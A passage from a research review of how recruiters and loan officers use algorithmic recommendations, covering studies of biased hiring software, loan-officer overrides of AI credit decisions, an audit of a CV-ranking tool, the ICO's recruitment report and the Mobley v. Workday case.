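Participants who said the software's recommendations weren't important to them were still influenced by some of its bias. Severe bias in line with stereotypes changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average, but severe bias against stereotypes changed them by 49 points. Perhaps people notice a familiar prejudice and discount it, but don't recognise an unfamiliar one. The analysis was exploratory, so this finding is better treated as an idea for another experiment.

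### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is probably that the American candidates were equally good. When a participant had no reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, a green tick was a convenient way to choose, and following it couldn't lead to a worse hire. This also wasn't automation bias in the strict sense, because nothing in the CVs showed that any single recommendation was wrong. The fault was in the pattern of recommendations, which a participant who saw one list of five people could hardly have detected when the bias was moderate.

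The professionals in Italy and Germany were comparing people who differed in age, education and income, and they had opinions about which of these mattered. The researchers had asked for those opinions first and then shown them a table of their answers, which may have encouraged them to stick to their own criteria. An experiment cited in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) also suggests that existing preferences matter. People chose from lists that software had balanced between men and women, which reduced gender bias for some occupations, but not where people strongly preferred one gender.

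Differences in presentation could also explain part of the gap. A tick or a cross is easy to follow when reviewers have four minutes for five CVs. The European software gave each applicant up to seven grades, and its users had to work out how these related to facts they could already see. Neither experiment deliberately varied explanations or warnings, so neither can show whether these help reviewers.

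Expertise may not explain the difference, even though one experiment used professionals and the other mostly didn't. Within the American sample, people with more hiring experience were no less influenced by the recommendations. Kaya and Bogers also describe a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality software, apparently because the experienced recruiters stopped making an effort.

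Pay probably explains less than it seems to. The professionals' pay depended on results and the Americans' didn't, but the difference came to less than a euro. If money had mattered much to the professionals, they should have followed the software more, since that paid better.

On this reading, the two experiments measured different situations, both of which occur in real work. A recruiter with an hour to read 40 similar CVs is in much the same position as the American volunteers, and the software's recommendations may well determine whom she interviews. A loan officer with firm views about income and debt is more like the European professionals. She will override the score more often, but a small part of any bias in it can still affect her decisions.

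### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Experiments can't show how often people consult recommendations when ignoring them is part of the normal routine. Kaya and Bogers studied this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a software-generated list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The data cover 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025.

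The recruiters skipped the list for 21,695 of those jobs, or 37 per cent. For the others, they looked at the list and then usually searched for more candidates themselves. Kaya and Bogers don't report how many of the people the recruiters contacted came from the list, although their gender figures imply that very roughly a quarter did. Neither form of independence from the list would show up in a laboratory experiment where every participant has to look at the recommendation.

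The researchers measured gender bias by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share of men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of being contacted. The results below are for the jobs where recruiters used the list.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, if recruiters had contacted them automatically | 0.71 |
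| People recruiters contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| People recruiters then found by searching | 0.88 |
| Everyone they contacted | 0.85 |

The recruiters' selection from the list was less skewed than the list itself, closing a little over a quarter of the gap between the software's ratio and equality. But their selection was still more skewed than the group they found on their own, so some of the software's bias passed through them here too.

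When recruiters skipped the list, the ratio was 0.81. Kaya and Bogers argue that using the list and then searching produces fairer results than either method alone, and that seeing the recommendations improves later searches. This is the weakest part of the study, because recruiters chose when to skip the list, based partly on the industry and on how hard the job seemed to fill. If they tended to skip it for jobs in which fewer women work, the ratio would be lower for those jobs regardless of what the software did.

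It is also unclear how the recruiters corrected the skew. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its search results, so they couldn't simply have added more women. They may have valued skills or experience that the software underrated and that women more often had. The researchers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps subconsciously, but that is harder to explain when gender is hidden. A ratio below 1 isn't proof of discrimination, since the comparison includes everyone with a CV online, whether or not they suited the job. But the mix of jobs is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the researchers compared candidates within each of 87 job categories, women were overrepresented in only 13.

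In lending, the bank managers Harding and Vasconcelos studied also agreed with the software about 55 per cent of the time. This suggests the software influenced them strongly, because they had 15 ratings to choose from. For the professionals choosing between two people, the same figure was close to chance. The lending study wasn't designed to show whether any bias in the scorecard reached the final ratings.

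### An experiment that could settle it

To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to vary both the quality of the candidates and the bias of the software in one experiment. Working recruiters and loan officers could judge pairs of invented applicants during their normal work. The two applicants would be equally good in some pairs, and one would be clearly better in others. The recommendation would favour one group of applicants to a known extent, and a control group of reviewers would see no recommendation. If the tie-breaking explanation is right, reviewers will follow biased software closely when the applicants are equally good and much less as the gap between them grows.

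Researchers should give some reviewers the same advice under a colleague's name. If reviewers follow it more than they follow the software, that would be evidence of algorithm aversion, which the Joint Research Centre's experiment couldn't provide. Researchers should also record each reviewer's own choices on similar files before she sees any recommendations. They could then test whether the software changes her mind less when it contradicts her preferences, instead of just counting how often the two agree.

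The experiment would have to be large, because small biases are hard to detect. To have a good chance of detecting that reviewers chose men 52 per cent of the time instead of 48, researchers would need about 2,400 decisions in each group, and more if each reviewer made many of them. Using invented files would protect real applicants from deliberately biased advice, but nobody would know how an invented borrower would have repaid. To get real outcomes, researchers could use the Joint Research Centre's method, in which real people do a task before reviewers judge them. The task would need to be closer to the job than adding up numbers, with enough money at stake for a professional to care about the result.

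## Do loan officers' overrides improve lending decisions?

In the laboratory experiments, reviewers mostly saw facts that the software had already used. A loan officer can ask an applicant about a lawsuit, or learn that her son will help with the repayments, so overrides are more likely to improve on a score in lending. Field studies suggest that they do so, on average, when the borrowers are small firms with little on record. But the gains are modest and depend on what the lender rewards, and some of the estimates rely on guesses about how loans that were never made would have turned out.

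### A slider for credit limits

The clearest evidence comes from trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, which assesses suppliers' customers. Its software predicts whether each customer will pay late and recommends a credit limit. Suppliers charge no interest on this credit, so their staff decide only how much to allow.

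At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider set to the recommended limit. Staff could move it towards "aggressive" or "conservative", and an email and a webinar told them to adjust it if they had their own information. The other half saw the recommendation as before, and neither half knew about the experiment. The researchers then compared how the two groups' nearly 500,000 customers paid in January and February 2019.

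Before the experiment, the credit that suppliers gave already differed from the recommended limit by about 51 per cent on average. After it began, the difference grew by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and can't show how suppliers would do with no discretion. Suppliers with the slider didn't lend more in total, but they cut many customers' limits a little and raised a smaller number by a lot.

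Suppliers with the slider had a 13 per cent larger reduction in late payment by customers than the control group, and a larger fall in the chance that a customer's debt went to a collection agency. Nearly all the improvement came from privately owned customers with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. For listed companies, and for private firms with accounts, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. Perhaps public sources already gave the software enough information about those firms, while a supplier's staff knew things about an obscure customer that appeared nowhere else. For example, one note on file records that a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start.

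Discretion made late payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Suppliers with the slider also had a 68 per cent larger increase in orders, so their staff may have accepted some late payment in exchange for sales. The software couldn't weigh sales against late payment, since its developers had trained it only to predict late payment. But Costello and colleagues had order figures only for each supplier as a whole, so they couldn't check whether the extra orders came from the riskier customers.

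Two months is a short time to judge credit, even when customers normally pay within weeks. The researchers hadn't registered in advance which kinds of customer they would compare. They later ran a data-driven search, which confirmed that staff used the slider most for private firms with little or no social media presence, but not that it helped most there. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

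Randomisation deals with much of the selective labels problem. The two groups of suppliers had similar customers, so the researchers could compare actual results instead of estimating how suppliers would have done without the slider. But they still saw payment only on credit that suppliers gave, so the result is good evidence that staff directed credit towards better payers but weak evidence about the customers they refused.

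### From officers to AI and back again

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made its decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired experienced officers to decide on the AI's recommendations. Regulators had capped its interest rate at 24 per cent, which limited how much extra it could charge risky borrowers to cover losses. Competition was also pushing it to lend to a wider range of small firms, for which soft information presumably matters more. The study covers only the period when officers and the AI worked together, so it doesn't show which of the three arrangements made the most money.

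The AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal. It also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal. The lender then assigns the application at random to an officer, who spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application. The officer makes the final decision and writes down her reasons.

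The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61 per cent of them, so most of the approvals were low-side overrides.

| | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit limit | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Average interest rate | 18.15 per cent | 14.51 per cent |
| Average term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Average profit per loan | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

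On these figures, the officers earned the lender about 9 per cent more than the AI would have, although their changes reduced the profit in about 43 per cent of cases.

### How the estimate works

The officers' profits come from real repayments, which Harding and Vasconcelos didn't use in their study of bank managers. Chen and colleagues estimate the AI's profits by assuming that a borrower with half the credit limit would have borrowed half as much and repaid in the same way. The size of the officers' gain depends heavily on this estimate.

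They give a worked example. The AI recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8 per cent, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 per cent. The borrower drew 100,000, on which the lender made 5,933. Under the AI's limit, the researchers assume, he would have drawn only 50,000, for a profit of 3,491. They therefore credit the officer with a gain of

(5,933 − 3,491) / 100,000 = 2.44 per cent of the amount drawn.

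But the AI's limit would have covered everything he actually borrowed. If he had still drawn 100,000, at the AI's higher rate, the profit would have been twice 3,491, or 6,982. The officer's contribution would then have been

(5,933 − 6,982) / 100,000 = −1.05 per cent.

The same decision counts as a gain or a loss depending on how much the borrower would have drawn. Chen and colleagues support their assumption by showing that people with higher limits borrow more. This is partly convincing, but an officer who has just spoken to an applicant may set a higher limit because the applicant says he needs more money. When the researchers instead assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount up to the AI's limit, most of the effects weakened, and several were no longer statistically significant.

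The estimate needs another assumption for the 61 per cent of loans that the AI would have refused. Chen and colleagues assume that the lender would have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average rate, and that this borrower would have repaid exactly as the real one did. If the AI can spot risk, the replacement might have repaid better, and in that case the officers' advantage would be smaller.

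Privacy law stops the lender from keeping records on applicants it refused. Chen and colleagues argue that this barely affects their comparison, because the lender told them that its officers rarely refuse anyone the AI approves. If that is accurate, the missing applicants are mostly people whom both the AI and an officer turned down, and the study includes nearly every override and its outcome. It still can't show whether the AI and the officers were wrong to refuse those applicants.

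### What soft information is worth

Because officers had to write down their reasons, Chen and colleagues could look for particular kinds of soft information. Research assistants sorted 2,000 comments by topic, and the researchers trained a language model on these to sort the rest. In one comment, an officer explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. A score based on the credit file would have reflected the debts without the explanation.

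Officers added more to profit when they recorded such facts. Their contribution was higher by 0.46 per cent of the amount drawn, or about CNY 460 on a loan of CNY 100,000, when they mentioned that the borrower's family would help. It was higher by 0.44 per cent when they explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow, and by about 0.22 per cent each for comments on the prospects of the business and for referrals from existing clients or acquaintances.

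These are correlations. An officer who has already decided to lend more than the AI recommends has more to justify, and may mention a borrower's helpful daughters for that reason. Soft information may be at least as useful when it leads an officer to refuse someone, but the study can't measure that because the comments come only from approved loans.

An older comparison also favours the officers. In *Why Hire Loan Officers?* (2014), Wang used records of about 32,000 borrowers from another Chinese lender between 2010 and 2013. The lender's officers read the whole file, including references, notes and photographs, and chose how much to lend. Wang estimated what an algorithm using only recorded data, such as income and credit scores, would have earned. The average officer added just over $35 of profit per loan and cost about $11, though some officers lost the lender money.

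Wang gave the algorithm an advantage by fitting it to the same repayments it then predicted, which makes the officers' success more impressive. But a more flexible model might have found patterns that this one missed. The lender also saw repayment only on loans it had made, so the comparison is more informative about how much to lend to accepted borrowers than about whom to accept.

Liu found the opposite at a Chinese small-business lender where officers also mainly decided how much to lend. According to Chen and colleagues, Liu's machine-learning model outperformed the officers because the officers handled recorded data badly. They used fewer facts, gave too much weight to striking ones, and tended to combine them linearly, so that a second missed payment counted as much as the first. Dawes had said much the same of experts in other fields.

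Wang's and Liu's findings can both be right. An officer may learn something useful in conversation and also misjudge the figures in the file. Whether she outperforms an algorithm then depends on how well the algorithm uses those figures, and algorithms have improved a great deal since 2013. This suggests having officers record soft information in a form the software can use, so that they don't have to work out how it should affect the size of the loan. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

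### Disagreeing at the right time

Even a well-informed officer improves on good software only if she disagrees with it in the right cases. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on this, in which each evaluator went through three steps:

1. She read a loan application and made her own decision.
2. She saw the algorithm's recommendation.
3. She made a final decision, which could follow the recommendation or reject it.

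The researchers varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale, the factors behind its recommendation. The final decisions were better than those made by either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Tian Lu's summary of his research, reports that showing the rationale helped when evaluators had plenty of information but did harm when they had little. One possible reason is that an evaluator who knows little about the applicant has nothing to check the rationale against.

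ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* reported that loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. But the researchers changed what evaluators could see, rather than simply telling them to be sceptical. Lu, one of the researchers, says in the article that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the rationale for a recommendation barely changed how often they disagreed, but it helped them choose when to do so.

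The most useful sign of a mistake was what the researchers call self-contradiction, when the factors the algorithm highlights don't fit together. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant but list her steady income and clean payment record among the main factors. Evaluators who noticed such an inconsistency were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and more likely to be right. Evaluators also disagreed because they generally judged applicants differently from the algorithm, but this didn't improve decisions. An officer who overrides a score because she usually weighs income more heavily than the algorithm does is therefore less likely to improve the decision than one who has noticed something wrong with the particular recommendation.

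When Lu calls the results fairer, he means that evaluators wrongly refused fewer people who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who would default. This doesn't show that women and men, or any other groups, were treated more equally. In a related experiment by Lu and Yingjie Zhang, evaluators narrowed the gap between men and women and reduced defaults compared with the algorithm alone, but only when they had both extensive information and an explanation of the algorithm's output.

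The source of the repayment records determines how far a finding about wrong refusals applies to ordinary applicants. A test built on past loans leaves out the applicants whom the lender considered weakest. The lender can include them by granting every loan during the test, though this causes some extra defaults.

### Targets, hometowns and tired officers

At the Zhejiang lender, Chen and colleagues found signs of an agency problem, meaning that an employee's interests differ from the employer's. The lender displayed the number of loans each officer had approved on a large screen. An officer's contribution to profit was lower by 0.70 per cent of the amount drawn when she was behind her colleagues' usual pace, by 1.00 per cent when she and the borrower came from the same province, and by 0.60 per cent when the employee who had prepared the application worked in a remote region, where officers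 find it harder to visit and check on staff.

Until July 2024 the lender had no formal policy for evaluating officers, and they had reason to concentrate on the number of loans they approved. It then began to give equal weight to that number and to the default rate on loans they had approved in the previous 12 months. The table shows how several circumstances affected an officer's contribution before and after the change, in percentage points of the amount drawn.

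| Circumstance | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower from the officer's home province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Application prepared in a remote region | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind her colleagues | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Family support mentioned | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Decision made in peak hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Officers seem to have become less generous to people from home and to have made better use of what they learned about families. But falling behind colleagues did more damage than before, perhaps because half of the evaluation still depended on the number of approvals. The lender changed the policy for everyone at once and, at about the same time, separated the lending department from the one that finds customers, so the new policy may not explain all of these differences.

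Pay can also affect whether loan officers use soft information. Costello and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and Ben-David in which incentives to find new loans led staff to disregard soft information and rely more on recorded data, and the loans then performed worse. A lender that pays for volume may lose the soft information that is the main benefit of employing loan officers.

Chen and colleagues also attribute some losses to algorithm aversion, but their evidence for this is weaker. They infer aversion when a borrower already has loans elsewhere or when an officer asks for documents that the AI has already processed. The contribution was 1.47 points lower in the first case and 0.48 points lower in the second, though the second difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the other factors. Neither result shows that officers rejected recommendations because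 a machine had made them, since borrowers with several loans are hard for anyone to assess and asking to see a bank statement may be a sensible check. One officer did tell them that more than ten years of experience gave officers better judgement than the model, which is more direct evidence of aversion, but only from one person.

To test for fatigue, the researchers measured officers' contribution during the busiest hours (10 to 11 am and 4 to 5 pm) and on working days next to public holidays. It was 0.23 points lower in the busy hours and 0.39 points lower around holidays. Tiredness is a plausible cause, though officers may also leave awkward cases until late in the day. The lender assigned applications to officers at random, but it didn't randomise the hour at which they decided.

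Together, these factors, from family support to holidays, explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in what officers added or lost. Better incentives and shorter queues would probably help, but most of the difference between good and bad overrides would remain unexplained.

### Changing the inputs

A bank might respond to these problems by forbidding overrides. Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a bank where the score determined approval, but loan officers entered the applicant's details and had incentives to make more loans. When an application fell short of the cut-off, officers tended to alter the entries and run the score again. Loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that many of the changes weren't honest corrections.

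A bank that looked only at overrides would miss an officer who raises an applicant's estimated income until the score passes and then approves the loan, because her decision agrees with the final recommendation. To detect this, the bank has to keep every version of the application and check whether scores cluster just above the cut-off. It also has to ask for evidence of the change, since an officer who finds a missing payslip has a good reason to run the score twice.

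Applicants can change the inputs too. Lu's research summary describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, where the share written using a language model ranged from none to 75 per cent. Evaluators approved more qualified borrowers when the share was between 15 and 30 per cent, and defaults didn't rise. When it was between 60 and 75 per cent, the applications sounded alike. Evaluators then made less effort and became more reluctant to approve, and the loans they made performed worse. If most applicants use such tools, officers will learn little from a well-written statement and will depend more on conversation and documents.

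### Unequal treatment

Discretion lets an officer take account of someone's circumstances, but it also lets her favour people she likes. The losses on borrowers from an officer's home province look like favouritism, because knowing more about these borrowers should have made her decisions more profitable. Another concern comes from the American bank that Collins and colleagues studied, whose own decisions produced a wider gap between richer and poorer applicants than the credit bureau's score would have.

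Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Algorithmic Bias*, found that evaluators at a microlending platform favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of what they believed about repayment. In simulations, removing either source of bias made lending fairer and more profitable. Machine-learning models trained on the evaluators' decisions and the resulting loans were less biased than the evaluators, even without correction for bias.

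Selective labels may help to explain why. If evaluators hold men to a higher standard, the men they accept will be unusually good borrowers. Men would then have strong repayment records in the data used to train a model, which would offset some of the evaluators' bias. This offset can't be relied on in general, because training data can also make the disadvantaged group look worse than it is.

Soft information can be accurate and still favour borrowers with social or family support. At the Zhejiang lender, 34 per cent of the loans went to people whom existing clients or acquaintances had recommended, and officers gave weight to relatives who could help with repayments. A borrower with no connections or prosperous children can't offer this kind of information, however reliable she is. Officers who use it may make the lender more money while widening the gap between people with and without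 support.

### From small firms to mass consumer credit

The gains in these studies are probably too small to persuade banks to review the unsecured consumer loans they now decide automatically. The Zhejiang officers contributed an average of about 0.2 per cent of the amount drawn, or €10 on a loan of €5,000. A half-hour meeting would usually cost more. Wang's officers added $35 per loan, but each earned about $7,500 a year and screened about 700 applications. A bank that paid $60,000 a year for the same work would spend about $86 per application.

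Many consumers also resemble the firms for which the slider made no difference. If someone has a salary and a long credit history, the software already has most of the information an officer would ask for. Soft information probably matters more for people with thin or unusual records, such as recent immigrants or the newly self-employed.

Default was also less costly for the Zhejiang lender than it would be for many banks. About 16 per cent of the loans had a payment more than ten days late, but the lender generally recovered its money eventually. China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy, and debt collectors may pressure borrowers by contacting their relatives and business associates. Where borrowers can discharge their debts in court, an officer who approves larger loans at lower rates takes a greater risk.

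A good officer might add more per case at a consumer lender, which can send its staff only the applicants near the cut-off. The Chinese officers decided every application, including easy ones, so their average gain doesn't show how much more an officer would add near the cut-off.

The largest study of consumer lending here favours automation. CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* describes a randomised experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams covering two million car loan applications across 40 American states. Chen and colleagues report that software outperformed human underwriters. The underwriters sometimes charged too little to win business, and they handled complex cases less well than the software did. But the experiment compared software with people working separately, so it doesn't show what underwriters would have added if they had seen the software's recommendation first.

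### The data that would settle it

A lender has no repayment records for high-side overrides, which are applications that officers refuse although the software recommended approval. It could get some by approving a random half of these applications. This should cost less than lending to people whom both the software and the officer would turn down. If the borrowers repaid as well as others with similar scores, the officers' refusals would have been mistakes.

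The test would need a fairly large lender, or several small ones. Researchers would need about 3,800 loans in each group to have a good chance of telling a default rate of 12 per cent from one of 10 per cent.

To measure the value of review as a whole, the lender would also have to let the software decide a random sample of applications by itself, including the amount and interest rate. The lender could then observe how much borrowers drew under the AI's terms, which Chen and colleagues had to guess.

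For each case, the lender should record the officer's view before she sees the recommendation, her final decision and reasons, and every change to the inputs. It should follow loans to the end of their term, because a borrower who pays for two months may default in the tenth. Credit bureaus could supply data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, though those loans may have been smaller or more expensive, and there would still be no repayment data for people whom every lender refused.

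## Can a recruiter correct rejections that nobody reviews?

Most of the loan officers in these studies saw the application whatever the software recommended. A recruiter with a ranked list usually reads from the top until she has enough people to interview, and the remaining applications lapse when someone takes the job. Those applicants miss out without anyone considering them, because the software ranked them low and someone decided how far down the list the recruiter would read.

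### What a perfect reader can't do

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. The recruiter reads only the top 50 on the software's list, and 30 of those are suitable. That is much better than random selection, which would include about five suitable people in 50. But even if the recruiter judges all 50 correctly and removes the 20 unsuitable people, she recovers none of the 70 suitable applicants further down the list.

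If the employer has ten vacancies, it may not mind, because 30 suitable candidates are plenty and at least 90 of the 100 applicants would be rejected anyway. But the ranking determines which suitable applicants get a chance. If it places older applicants lower for reasons unrelated to the job, the recruiter can't correct that by judging the top 50 fairly.

She could find out roughly how many people the ranking misses by reading a random 50 of the other 950 applications. On average she would find

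50 × 70/950 = 3.7 suitable people.

If she found four suitable people in the sample of 50, she would estimate that 4/50 × 950, or 76, were below the line. This estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to about 180. But the employer would still learn that the ranking misses a fair number of suitable people, which it can't learn from the top 50 however carefully she reads them.

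### A tool that only suggests an order

An employer could also use the ranking only to decide what to read first. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool designed for this, the CV Priority Sorter. They built it themselves for AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for academic vacancies.

A hiring committee pastes in the job advertisement and uploads the CVs. The software removes names, contact details and dates of birth, but keeps the names of universities. It converts each CV and the advertisement into 384 numbers that represent their content, then ranks the CVs by their similarity to the advertisement and by matching keywords. Once the committee has marked three CVs as relevant and three as irrelevant, the software trains a model on those marks and updates the ranking after each new mark. If a mark conflicts strongly with the CV's score, the software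 prompts the committee to recheck the CV. It discards the model when the session ends, and it never trains on past hiring decisions.

For the audit, the researchers had a language model write 300 CVs for a real vacancy, an assistant professorship in computer science. They specified how well each invented candidate met the job's requirements, so they knew which 150 were relevant. No committee took part, and the researchers supplied the correct marks themselves. Someone reading in the tool's order would have found 95 per cent of the relevant candidates after reading 49 per cent of the CVs, compared with 95 per cent of the CVs in an arbitrary order and 47.5 per cent in a perfect one.

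The researchers then looked for reasons to distrust this result and found that the language model had written longer CVs for stronger candidates. Sorting the CVs by character count alone would have put all 75 of the best at the top. They generated a new set with similar lengths, and the tool still came close to the best possible order. But in the new set, counting mentions of the conferences and journals named in the advertisement separated the candidates almost perfectly, so the test was still easier than real hiring.

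The button that suggested which CV to mark next was also faulty. It chose the CVs whose predicted relevance was least certain, which is a standard way to train a model with few examples. The committee had to read these CVs, and most were irrelevant. After 120 suggestions, it would have found only about 22 relevant candidates. To find 95 per cent of the 150 relevant candidates, or 143, it would have to read at least 121 more CVs. That would bring the total to 241 out of 300, more than if it had marked none. The button now suggests CVs from across the range, and the researchers advise committees to mark a couple of dozen and stop.

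They also found that a middle initial could stop the software from recognising a name, and they fixed this. One of the software's measures of agreement with the committee fell as the committee marked more CVs, even though the ranking was no worse. A committee watching that number might have concluded that its extra work was making the ranking worse.

Mohammadi and colleagues say the worst that can happen is a poor reading order, because the committee still reads everything and makes every decision. That is true only if the committee keeps reading to the end, which the audit didn't test. The audit's main result also gives a tired committee a good reason to stop halfway.

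How far a recruiter reads can matter as much as how well the CVs are ranked. When the researchers reduced the share of relevant CVs to 10 per cent, the tool placed 95 per cent of them in the first 16 per cent of the pile. In a pile of 1,000 with 100 suitable people, a recruiter would find 95 of them by reading 160 files. Someone who stops at 50 can't find more than 50, even with a perfect ranking. Real CVs would be harder to sort than these, but an employer with a good ranking might recover many of the suitable people it misses by reading a hundred more files.

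### Employers who thought their staff were deciding

The ICO's March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, describes what happens to low-ranked applicants at real employers. According to its *Introduction*, the ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025 that it thought were likely to use automated recruitment tools. It found them through web searches, vendors' case studies, and the employers' privacy notices. It met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO also examined documents such as risk assessments.

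Most of the 37 employers said their software only supported human decisions. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and all 16 have agreed to act on its recommendations. The ICO chose employers that were likely users, so the figure isn't an estimate for British employers in general. Taking part was voluntary, and the exercise wasn't a formal audit.

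The employers' mistake is understandable, because they typically asked hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select people by hand for the next stage. But managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the report. In one of its case studies, software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review them all. She concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the rejection of the reds as automated, even though she properly considered the greens for the same job.

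An employer that checks its hiring process by following only successful candidates would therefore find human review at every step, so it has to follow unsuccessful candidates to find the rejections that nobody reviewed.

Under the ICO's guidance, employers can either give every candidate a real review or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law requires, including a chance to challenge the result. The second option is cheaper, but it leaves applicants to find the mistakes. A rejected applicant doesn't know whether she came 51st or 951st, and she may not know that software ranked her, because most of the privacy notices the ICO saw were too vague to make this clear.

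Some applicants are rejected before the ranking. The ICO's *Key findings* describe "kill questions", which are yes-or-no questions about matters such as the right to work in the UK. The ICO doesn't treat the result as a decision, because the software only applies a fixed rule. An applicant who clicks the wrong answer by accident may therefore have no right to a human review under these provisions.

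The ICO studied procedures and not outcomes, so it can't say how many suitable people these employers rejected.

### Rejected by one employer after another

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether being able to apply elsewhere protects an applicant from a mistake by one employer's software. They used the records of pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games.

The first test was for adverse impact, which US regulators use as a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Adverse impact exists when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The second figure is 90 per cent of the first, so the software passes this test.

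However, combining positions can hide large differences between them. Suppose a bank's model recommends 60 per cent of White applicants and 30 per cent of Black ones, while a warehouse's model does the reverse. If each receives the same number of applications from both groups, the combined rate for each group is 45 per cent, although both models fail the test. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to the positions that disadvantaged them. If those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

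These findings don't prove illegal discrimination, since an employer can defend a test that is relevant to the job. But they may understate the problem, because about 60 per cent of applicants didn't report their race. Either way, a recruiter who sees only recommended candidates can't discover the disparity, because she doesn't know who was rejected.

The researchers also found that 10 per cent of people who applied for four positions received no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. If rejections were independent and each position had the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, the figures would be about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found more people rejected for every position they applied for than chance would produce.

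This is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad performance could affect every application they made through pymetrics in that time. Also, 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one employer, so anyone who failed one of these models at one employer was certain to fail it at another.

But some applicants may be weaker than others, and different human recruiters would also tend to reject them. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, in which rejections by different firms looked independent. The comparison is limited because the earlier researchers had designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, which left less reason for the same ones to be rejected repeatedly.

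A simulation gives better evidence that the people rejected everywhere were suited to some jobs, at least by the software's standards. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. When they simulated a more realistic search among related jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below one in 1,000. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

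A recruiter can't correct this pattern, even if she reads every file her employer receives, because she sees only one rejection. That rejection may be reasonable, and she doesn't know that 15 other employers have rejected the same person based on the same games.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday supplies recruitment software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. According to his complaint, one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers.

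In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for Northern California, allowed his main discrimination claims to continue. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. That reasoning would not cover a company whose software merely carried out an employer's fixed instructions. In May 2025 she provisionally let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over can join if they have applied through Workday since September 2020 and didn't get a recommendation. Workday says that its customers control their hiring and that its software doesn't decide for them.

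Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. A collective action of this kind needs only modest support at the first stage, and the judge can break up the group after examining the evidence more closely.

The case still matters for rejections that nobody reviews, because it depends partly on what employers delegated to the software. An employer can't easily say that its recruiters made the decision if they never opened the file. If the agency argument succeeds, applicants will also be able to sue the company whose software screened them at many employers, instead of working out what happened at each one.

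### Would reading every application help?

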